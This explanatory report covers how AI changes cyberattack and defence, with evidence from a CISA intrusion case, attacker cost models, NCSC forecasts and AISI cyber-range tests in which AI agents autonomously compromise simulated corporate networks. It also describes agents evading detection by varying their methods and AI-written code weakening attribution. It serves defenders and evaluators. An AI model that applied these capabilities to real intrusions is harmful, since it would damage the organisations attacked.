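# How advanced AI changes cyberattack and cyberdefence, and what defenders need to know about it

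## How does a cyberattack work, and what do defenders do about it?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, steal from or disrupt a computer system against its owner's wishes. Attackers range from lone criminals to state intelligence services, and most of them want money or secrets. Cyberdefence is everything the owner and the owner's allies do to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. AI systems can now do substantial parts of the work on both sides. They can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and run long stretches of an intrusion with little human direction. How much this changes, and what defenders need to know about it, depends on how an ordinary attack works.

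### One intrusion from start to finish

In July 2024, intruders spent about three weeks inside the network of a large US federal agency before anyone noticed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped investigate and published an account in September 2025. The account doesn't mention AI, and the intruders mostly used tools that anyone can download, so the case is a good example of an ordinary cyberattack.

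The agency ran GeoServer, a program for publishing maps and geographic data, on machines that anyone on the internet could reach. On 30 June 2024 a critical vulnerability in GeoServer became public. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and this one let people without an account run their own code on the server. An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. A patch is a fix for a flaw, and the patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system. The GeoServer flaw was no longer a zero-day when the intruders arrived, but the agency had not fixed it.

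The intruders began with reconnaissance, scanning the agency's public servers until they found one with the flaw. CISA later found traces of the scan in the web logs, coming from the same internet address used for the break-in. The intruders first gained access on 11 July, eleven days after the flaw became public. They then made sure they could return, mainly by planting web shells, which are small scripts that let an outsider control a web server through ordinary-looking web requests.

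From that foothold, the intruders mapped the internal network and guessed passwords by brute force. They moved from the map server to a web server and then to a database server, which security teams call lateral movement. To control the machines from outside, they installed a free proxy tool that relayed traffic from their own server, an arrangement called command and control. On 24 July they broke into a second GeoServer machine through the same flaw.

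An intrusion normally ends with the intruders doing what they came for, but CISA's list of their techniques stops at command and control and includes no theft or damage. A ransomware attack on the State of Nevada in August 2025 did end in damage. In ransomware attacks, criminals typically lock up the victim's data and demand payment for its release. Meny (2025) announced for the governor's office, in *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, that Nevada had refused to pay and had taken 28 days to recover. The state got back about 90% of the affected data.

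The usual map of this sequence comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drew on intrusions that the company saw between 2004 and 2010 and divided an attack into seven stages, which they called the kill chain:

1. reconnaissance, the choice and study of a target;
2. weaponisation, which packs an exploit together with a remote-control program;
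3. delivery, for instance as an email attachment;
4. exploitation, when the intruder's code runs;
5. installation of a lasting foothold;
6. command and control;
7. actions on objectives, such as copying files out.

The scheme fits a booby-trapped document better than it fits the GeoServer case, where the intruders sent their exploit straight to an exposed server and had little to package. But in both cases the attacker has to get through every stage, so the defender can stop the attack by breaking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that such attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, but this depends on defenders putting countermeasures in place faster than attackers change their methods. AI could change the speed of either side.

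### The defender's side of the same attack

Defenders start by reducing exposure. They find out which of their machines face the internet, disconnect those that don't need to, and harden the rest. This is difficult for large organisations because they lose track of what they own, and CISA recommends continuous scanning to discover and check internet-facing systems.

The next step is patching, but attackers can strike before a patch is due. In the federal case, CISA added the GeoServer flaw on 15 July to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, a list of flaws that attackers are already using and that federal agencies must fix by set deadlines. The intruders took the second server nine days later, while the agency was still within its deadline. Patching everything at once is also rarely possible. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), a reference document for the Internet Engineering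 Task Force, the body that sets internet standards, points out that old systems can be very hard or even impossible to update.

Defenders also need to detect the attacks they fail to prevent. The agency used endpoint detection and response software, which monitors individual machines for suspicious activity and raises alerts. On 15 July, four days into the intrusion, the software flagged the proxy tool on the first GeoServer machine, but nobody saw the alert. The web server in the middle of the intruders' route didn't have the software. The agency's security team noticed the intrusion on 31 July, after an alert about a suspicious file on the database server.

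Response was also uneven. The team contained the intrusion quickly and then called in CISA, but its response plan had no procedure for bringing in outsiders, and the agency had not tested the plan for a long time. The outside investigators could not see all the logs at first, and they had to wait for a change-control board before they could install their own monitoring tools. Recovery, the last job, means clearing out every foothold and restoring systems and data. Meny credits Nevada's recovery to incident playbooks and vendor agreements that the state already had in place. That is a government press office describing its own government, but the federal agency's trouble with an untested plan also supports the view that preparation helps.

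### Indicators, techniques and the MITRE framework

Threat intelligence is information that defenders gather about who attacks, how and with what tools, so that others can protect themselves. It is useful because attackers repeat themselves. Building new tools and renting new servers for every victim costs money, so they reuse both.

Hutchins and colleagues illustrate the effect with one group that tries three times in seven months to break into the same organisation. In December the defenders block the delivery and find that it contained a zero-day exploit they had no protection against. In March the group returns with the same exploit in new packaging and gets past the earlier detection, but a defence at another stage stops it. By June the defenders have protections at every stage from weaponisation to command and control. A zero-day exploit is therefore less valuable than it sounds if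 the attacker reuses something else that the defenders already recognise.

Defenders often share indicators of compromise, which are concrete traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint, that others can search for. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from the file's contents. A technique is a way of doing something, such as guessing passwords by brute force, regardless of which program or server the attacker uses. David Bianco, a security architect, ranked such clues by how much trouble an attacker has in changing each one. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* describes his ranking, which he called the Pyramid of Pain. The version below follows Paine and runs from the easiest to change to the hardest.

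| What defenders look for | What the attacker must do to escape it |
|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Recompile the program or make a trivial change to the file |
| Internet address | Move to other addresses or another provider, and perhaps edit the code |
| Domain name | Choose and register another plausible name |
| Traces on the network or machine, such as the rhythm at which malware calls home | Rework the malware; some traces are outside the attacker's control |
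| Tool | Replace software on which the operation depends |
| Technique | Work out a different way of attacking |

Clues near the top of this table are precise but fragile. A file fingerprint matches one file and almost never gives a false alarm, and a small firm with no security team can load a list of fingerprints into its antivirus software at little cost. Techniques stay useful as clues for much longer but are harder to use. An intruder running a remote administration tool can look much like a support technician, and telling them apart takes trained analysts. Paine advises collecting clues at every level and adds that a clue is of little help without context, such as its role in the attack and when it was last seen in use.

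CISA's advisory on the federal case contains both indicators and techniques. The indicators are two internet addresses and seven file fingerprints, all from July and August 2024, so they were more than a year old when the advisory was published. CISA cautions that some of the addresses may have legitimate uses. The 22 techniques have remained far more useful, because scanning for known flaws and guessing passwords were common before 2024 and still are.

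The code numbers for those techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE began it in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders already inside Windows networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the reason for an action and a technique as the means. A procedure is one specific use of a technique. In the federal case, the tactic was obtaining credentials, the technique was brute force, and the procedure was the group's attempts to guess passwords for the agency's internal web services. Unlike the kill chain, the catalogue puts its tactics in no fixed order, because real intruders change their immediate goals as they go.

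Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK, from October 2026, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacking business and government networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It adds AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

The catalogue gives security teams a common language. A company can check which techniques its monitoring would catch, and investigators can compare attackers who have never used the same server. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic made this kind of comparison by mapping the behaviour of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. MITRE draws mainly on public incident reports, so the catalogue is likely to lack methods that no victim or investigator has written about.

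### Agents, scaffolds and open-weight models

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, including computer code. An AI agent is a language model that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and uses them to work through a task in many steps with little or no human direction. For example, an agent with a network scanner can read the scan's results, choose and carry out the next step, and use the outcome to decide what to do after that.

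The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it those tools, a memory and a plan of work. What a model can do depends a good deal on its scaffold. Anthropic expects the scaffold to become the best sign of how dangerous an attacker is, better than the attacker's requests to the model, because it lets a model link the stages of an attack without a person in between.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. People use a closed model through the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts. The developer can't monitor how people use a downloaded model. According to IISD's summary, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* finds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put their lag behind the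 leading closed models at less than a year.

### The argument in four claims

Many people who work on AI and security hold that defenders should get detailed information about AI-enabled attacks. The argument for this breaks down into four claims:

1. AI raises the number of cyberattacks and the skill behind them.
2. Defenders can adapt, if they know how.
3. Defenders now lack the detail they would need.
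4. Supplying that detail does more good than harm.

Each can fail while the other three hold.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre strongly supports the claim that attacks will grow. Its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to change their goals. However, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported in November that software makers were finding and fixing vulnerabilities much faster, while experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Even if AI makes attackers more capable, attacks could rise only modestly if something other than skill limits them, such as the difficulty of turning access into money.

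The federal agency's case shows that informed defenders do not always adapt. The flaw was public, it was on an official list of flaws under attack, and the agency's own software had raised an alert, but the agency had no one to act on this in time. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for longstanding weaknesses in British organisations, and more information will not give them the money to replace old systems.

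Defenders may not lack detail about attacks, either. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues, in a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years and that the constant change people describe is largely an illusion. If AI agents use the same techniques, the public catalogue already covers most of what they do. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, takes a similar view of the techniques, but Martin quotes him as saying that the risk is rising, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can find and exploit old weaknesses on a new scale. If he is right, there is good reason to expect more attacks, but less reason to think that defenders lack vital knowledge about them.

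Finally, publishing a detail could do net harm even if defenders lack it, want it and are ready to use it, because attackers read the same publications. The intruders in the federal case struck eleven days after the GeoServer flaw became public, though it is unknown whether they learned of it from the announcement. Because of this risk, many researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker privately and publish only after a fix is available or a deadline has passed, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

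## How could AI increase the number and the sophistication of attacks?

AI could increase the number and sophistication of cyberattacks through cheaper labour, uplift and autonomy. Cheaper labour lets the same people make more attempts. Uplift is the extra capability an attacker gains from using an AI system, and it lets less skilled people carry out harder tasks. Autonomy lets an attack run for long stretches without a person directing it. These mechanisms act at different stages of an intrusion and have different limits.

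### Where each mechanism acts

AI lowers attackers' labour costs mostly before the break-in. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds the effect of AI most visible in reconnaissance and delivery. Attackers use language models to gather public information about a target, map its organisation and write phishing messages, which try to trick people into clicking a link or revealing a password. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditional ones. Attackers also begin scanning for a newly announced flaw within minutes, often before security teams have finished reading the announcement.

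In all of this, AI speeds up work that attackers already did, which matters because labour was the bottleneck. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that the shortage of skilled people has shaped cybercrime for more than a decade. Attackers could spend months on one valuable target, as they did with the credit bureau Equifax, or they could run a generic tool against thousands of systems. They did not have enough skilled people to tailor an attack to every target.

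AI helps attackers most with work that takes knowledge, such as writing an exploit, adapting malware or moving through an unfamiliar network. CrowdStrike, a security company cited by CSIS, judges that the biggest gains will probably go to moderately resourced groups such as the ransomware gang Akira, which has hit over 250 organisations. These groups know enough to check a model's output, but previously lacked the people to do more. Beginners often can't tell when the code is wrong. Two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, contain the same encryption flaws, which CSIS traces to templates from WormGPT, an AI tool for criminals. Among the most capable attackers, the Russian group Fancy Bear built a language model into malware called LAMEHUG, but CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness.

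Beginners may not stay at a disadvantage, because an agent that can run its own code and detect when it fails needs less checking by its user.

Autonomy makes the most difference after the break-in, when an intruder has to look around, decide what is worth taking and react to obstacles. This used to require a person for each victim. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to read a victim's documents, identify the valuable assets and tailor the extortion. Ransomware gangs have mostly relied on one generic method because customising it cost too much. Agents that need no supervision could also increase the number of attacks more than tools that only speed up a criminal's work, because the criminal could run as many copies as the computing budget allows.

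### The attacker's arithmetic

For an attacker who wants money, the average result of one attempt is

expected profit = pV − c

where p is the chance of success, V is the payoff from a success and c is the cost of the attempt. The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose that p is 1% and V is $20,000, so that an attempt brings in $200 on average. If the attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labour, the attacker loses $4,800. If an AI agent does the same work for $50, the attacker gains $150.

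| Cost per attempt | Average profit (p = 1%, V = $20,000) | Lowest p that breaks even at V = $20,000 | Lowest V that breaks even at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −$4,800 | 25% | $500,000 |
| $50 | +$150 | 0.25% | $5,000 |

The last column shows why small organisations should worry. An attack with a 1% chance of extracting $8,000 from a dental practice, the most it could pay, earns $80 on average. That attack would lose money if it cost $5,000, but at $50 it makes an average profit of $30, and attackers could target many such practices.

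AI could also make obscure software worth attacking. Building an exploit costs the same however many victims it reaches, so attackers have concentrated on widely used programs. A $50,000 exploit costs $5 per target if 10,000 organisations run the program, but $2,500 if only 20 do. Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to cut this fixed cost, which would open up what they call the long tail of niche web services, embedded devices and other barely maintained systems. The agents don't have to be expert hackers, because cheap attempts can be profitable even if most of them fail.

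Cheaper labour lowers the cost of an attempt, c. Uplift raises the chance of success, p, or lets the attacker pursue a larger payoff, V. Autonomy lets one person make the same attempt thousands of times. In the example, lower cost matters more than better persuasion. If AI-written phishing raised p from 1% to 4.5%, and nothing changed after the click, a $5,000 attempt would still lose $4,100 on average.

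Defenders can make attacks unprofitable by lowering p, but they have to lower it further as attacks get cheaper. When an attempt cost $5,000, it was enough to keep the attacker's chance of success below 25%. When an attempt costs $50, defenders have to keep it below 0.25%. Defenders also benefit from scale, because a patch that many organisations install can bring p close to zero for all of them, so that thousands of attempts fail together. They can also lower V, for instance with backups that give the victim less reason to pay.

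The formula fits criminals much better than spies, because Zhuo and colleagues assume an attacker who is skilled, short of labour and interested in total profit across many victims. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's files will keep trying at a cost that would ruin a criminal.

### What remains scarce

Even when attempts are cheap, criminals still face other work and expenses. In the example, 10,000 attempts produce about 100 victims, and someone has to negotiate with them, collect the money and launder it. Attackers can instead sell the access to other criminals, but a large increase in stolen logins would probably lower the price. More attempts also require more servers, domain names and accounts, which defenders can block and providers can close.

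Attacking many targets also makes an attacker easier to detect. An agent that probes thousands of networks gives thousands of defenders a chance to notice it, and the first to do so can share indicators of the attack with the rest. Zhuo and colleagues expect agents to avoid some of this detection by varying their methods and behaving like ordinary logged-in users. Neither effect is clearly stronger in principle, because the balance depends on how similar the attacker's copies of the agent are.

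The cost of an attempt, c, also includes the risk of arrest. Suppose each attempt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of arrest and the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid prison. That adds $100 to the cost of an attempt and cuts the $150 profit to $50. After 10,000 such attempts, the chance of at least one arrest is about 63%. AI may weaken this deterrent because, according to CSIS, AI-written code and messages lack the personal habits that investigators use to link an attack to a group. The deterrent was already weak for criminals in countries that don't pursue them.

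### Nine models of the risk

The example above uses invented numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate real ones in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur diverting invoices to a state stealing secrets. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage from a success.

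The researchers calculated an attack's chance of success by identifying the MITRE ATT&CK tactics it can't do without, then multiplying the chances of getting through each one, given success at those before it. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. In a hypothetical six-step attack, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% would raise the overall chance from 26% to 53%.

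For every scenario, the researchers first used incident data and case studies to estimate a baseline without useful AI, which one expert reviewed. To link what an AI system can do to changes in the four factors, they used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding flaws. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The study compares AI that matches the best results as of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, with a hypothetical system that solves every task.

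The researchers approached 43 human experts, nine of whom estimated the risk from ransomware against small firms in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Modelling one scenario takes 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts. They then drew repeatedly at random from the estimates to produce a range of possible damage for each scenario.

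Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025, most of all in amateur phishing. It rose significantly further with the hypothetical system. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure. This is some evidence against the idea that damage rises simply because the same criminals try more often.

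The two ransomware models fit the profit calculation better. More attackers targeted small firms, while the number targeting large firms hardly changed. The two models of attacks on infrastructure gave a mixed result. The number of attackers grew more for large facilities, but the number of successful attacks on them grew less.

At the 2025 level of AI, expected damage fell in two scenarios: state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead such attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages for reasons unrelated to AI. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers.

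The inputs to these estimates are weak throughout, as Murray and colleagues discuss at length. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so even the baseline chances of success are partly guesswork. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people, yet the largest estimated increase is in phishing. In the one scenario with both human and simulated experts, the humans expected a much larger increase in damage, in places more than ten times as large. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system and that defenders change nothing, and both assumptions push the estimates up.

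Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The study is more useful for showing which quantities experts disagree about, particularly the numbers of attackers and attempts. The level of AI it calls "current" is also more than a year old.

### The official British forecast to 2028

Government analysts have better access to incident data, but they publish less of their reasoning. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers the period to 2028, and the agency's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. The NCSC's Annual Review of November 2026 gives its main forecasts in British intelligence's standard probability terms, in which "likely" means about 55–75%, "highly likely" about 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

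According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the Review considers it almost certain that AI will act as a force multiplier. It also considers it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. In a June lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's Richard Horne made a less certain prediction, that AI would "likely" be used by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

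On sophistication, the Review shares Horne's view that AI mainly lets attackers use old methods at a new scale, as ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports.

A single ransomware attack would confirm the forecast about infrastructure, but it would reveal little about the overall number of attacks. A forecast that something will happen "routinely" is harder to test, because the word sets no threshold. The agency's earlier forecasts are also hard to test. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, and its assessment to 2027 again expected them to become more frequent and intense. In both cases the NCSC did not specify how large the increase would be, so almost any increase would confirm the forecast.

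The agency later reported, in a statement on 24 November, that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to agentic offensive frameworks (ready-made scaffolds for automated security testing) combined with cheap, capable open models.

### The sceptical case

CSIS accepts that attacks are becoming faster and cheaper, but disputes that defenders should prepare above all for autonomous AI and new zero-days, calling such fears "understandable, but misplaced". CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but most of those attacks relied on existing techniques. The count would also rise if more groups started using AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

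Much of the sceptical case rests on evidence about how intruders get in. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that weak control of identities, such as logins, played a material part in almost 90% of the security company Palo Alto Networks' investigations. An attacker with a working password doesn't need a zero-day. The NCSC likewise reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or the exploitation of a remote service.

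CSIS also calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the work, and CSIS treats it as one of the first confirmed cases. CSIS considers a breach of Mexican government agencies more representative, because one capable person used AI to work far faster but still directed every stage.

This argument may not hold for long. CSIS made it after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, a model that found thousands of serious zero-days and produced working exploits in 72.4% of attempts in testing. The argument therefore depends on attackers not having access to models as capable as the best ones. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected companies, but that does not stop other developers from building equally capable models.

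In late October, governments and companies rushed out updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language vital to 70% of websites, ABC News reports. On 1 December the NCSC called new results from a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. These events show that AI can find new flaws and break into hard targets, but not yet that criminals routinely use it to do so.

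### What each view predicts

The two sides disagree less about the number of attacks than the headlines suggest. Zhuo and colleagues worry about skilled criminals who are short of labour, and CSIS expects much the same people to gain most. They disagree mainly about whether human direction will remain the bottleneck. If it does, AI will multiply the output of existing groups by a modest factor. Otherwise, output will be limited by computing costs and by how much criminals can cash out, and that limit could be far higher.

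| Evidence to look for | If cheap, autonomous attacks are arriving | If AI mostly speeds up familiar work |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | One operator runs many intrusions at once, and agents choose the next steps | An operator directs each stage of each intrusion |
| Victims | Many small organisations and users of obscure software | Much the same victims, hit sooner after a flaw becomes public |
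| Ways in | More exploits for flaws that nobody had published | Stolen logins, phishing and known flaws |
| Attackers | Newcomers complete whole intrusions | Mid-level groups gain most |

The NCSC's forecast falls between the columns. It expects familiar ways in, but on a scale that human operators could hardly manage by hand.

Incident counts will be a poor guide to whether more small firms are being attacked. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. A wave of $5,000 extortions against small firms would barely change the number rated nationally significant, and many of those firms would never report the attack.

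## How well do AI systems attack networks and software in controlled tests?

Researchers test how well AI systems hack by using puzzles, real programs and simulated networks that they control. Scores have risen quickly. In early 2026, the best model in one large study completed less than a third of a simulated corporate break-in on a modest budget. By November, a newer model took over a much better secured network in every run. These results are easy to misread because each kind of test includes only part of a real attack.

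### What each kind of test measures

| Kind of test | What the AI system gets | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | A small system with a deliberate weakness | Retrieving a hidden piece of text | Linking many steps together |
| Known flaw | A description of a real vulnerability | Crashing the program or running code in it | Finding the flaw |
| Unknown flaw | A program, with or without its source code | A real flaw that nobody pointed out | Most of the intrusion that follows |
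| Cyber range | A starting machine and a goal | Reaching the goal, or some of the steps towards it | Usually, people who respond to the attack |

Security professionals call the puzzles capture-the-flag challenges, after the hidden text, or "flag". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, with the top grade requiring ten years or more in security. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could solve a puzzle at the top grade before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4%.

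*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes several tests that use known flaws in real software. CyberGym has 1,507 old vulnerabilities, and the model has to cause a crash that no longer happens once the flaw is fixed. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how close the model gets to running its own code. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives credit only if the model runs its own code, though with the standard protections switched off.

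Models can reach the top score on such tests within months. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. The lower score is more useful to defenders, who need to know how fast an attacker could exploit a flaw that has just become public. GPT-6 Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which is better than it sounds, because the benchmark's developers estimate that only 60–70% of its flaws let an attacker run code at all.

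Testing whether a model can find unknown flaws is harder, because there is no answer key. Testers can plant flaws, but these are artificial. They can also check every flaw a model reports in real software, but this takes a lot of expert time. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could still tell the best models apart.

Cyber ranges are the tests closest to a whole intrusion, but they differ in how much information the model gets. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes 8 simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and a separate set of 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. The best of six AI systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, exploited 16.1% of the web vulnerabilities when given only the application's address, and 33.0% when given more concrete hints. On the internal networks, hints raised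 its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the weak spot, and a test that gives the model its location removes that difficulty.

### From two steps to a whole network

AISI measured the trend over eighteen months in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, using two cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, where the attacker tries to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack's 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, include stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The second, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

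AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It set their budgets in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Ten times more computation improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get this gain.

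The number of steps rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number:

steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the range's 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, a gain of about 6 steps for a tenfold increase in tokens. As a rough extrapolation, if that rate continued, it would need several hundred times more than 100 million tokens to average all 32 steps. A 100-million-token run cost about $85, so finishing the range through a bigger budget alone would have cost tens of thousands of dollars per run.

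The later steps are also harder. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that a human expert would need only about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 for the whole attack. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to about 20 hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven, and none completed more than three.

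Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each, and averaged 22 steps. It failed on Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Epoch AI explains that some of the first comparisons between the two companies' models used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations. That helps explain why some commentators saw little difference between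 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds in three could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three completions to six may be partly luck. The improvement since GPT-4o, which rarely got past the second step, is much larger and too large to be luck.

### Zero Energy, a network with no planted way in

The Last Ones tests AI systems on a weakly defended network with a deliberate route through it. For its next test, AISI spent five months building a hardened network with no such route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December.

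*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) draws on AISI's technical report to describe the design of Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture. AISI had planted no attack route, so it needed expert review for some assurance that it had not left an easy one by accident. The network has three separately managed Windows environments, for corporate work, administration and research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines.

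Each model started on a machine with standard security-testing tools, network access and no login for the company's systems. It had to gain administrative control of the research environment and prove it by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it no other guidance.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
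| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The headline's figure is for the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. AISI also thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

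The models' methods surprised AISI more than their speed. Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's risk scale. OpenAI reserves that level for models that can either write working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes closer to testing the second condition. The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

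A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI therefore treats the result as a test of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. The next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

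This error weakens the result less than it might seem to, because real intruders often get in with a stolen login, and the models in Zero Energy had none. But it's unclear from the test whether the models would have got past the company's outer defences.

The lack of live defenders is a more serious limit. The network had automated security software, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra could experiment for 15 hours without anyone disconnecting a machine or resetting a password. The test therefore did not measure whether the model could stay hidden or keep its access once someone was looking for it.

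AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that shields stored credentials, because they did not work well on simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

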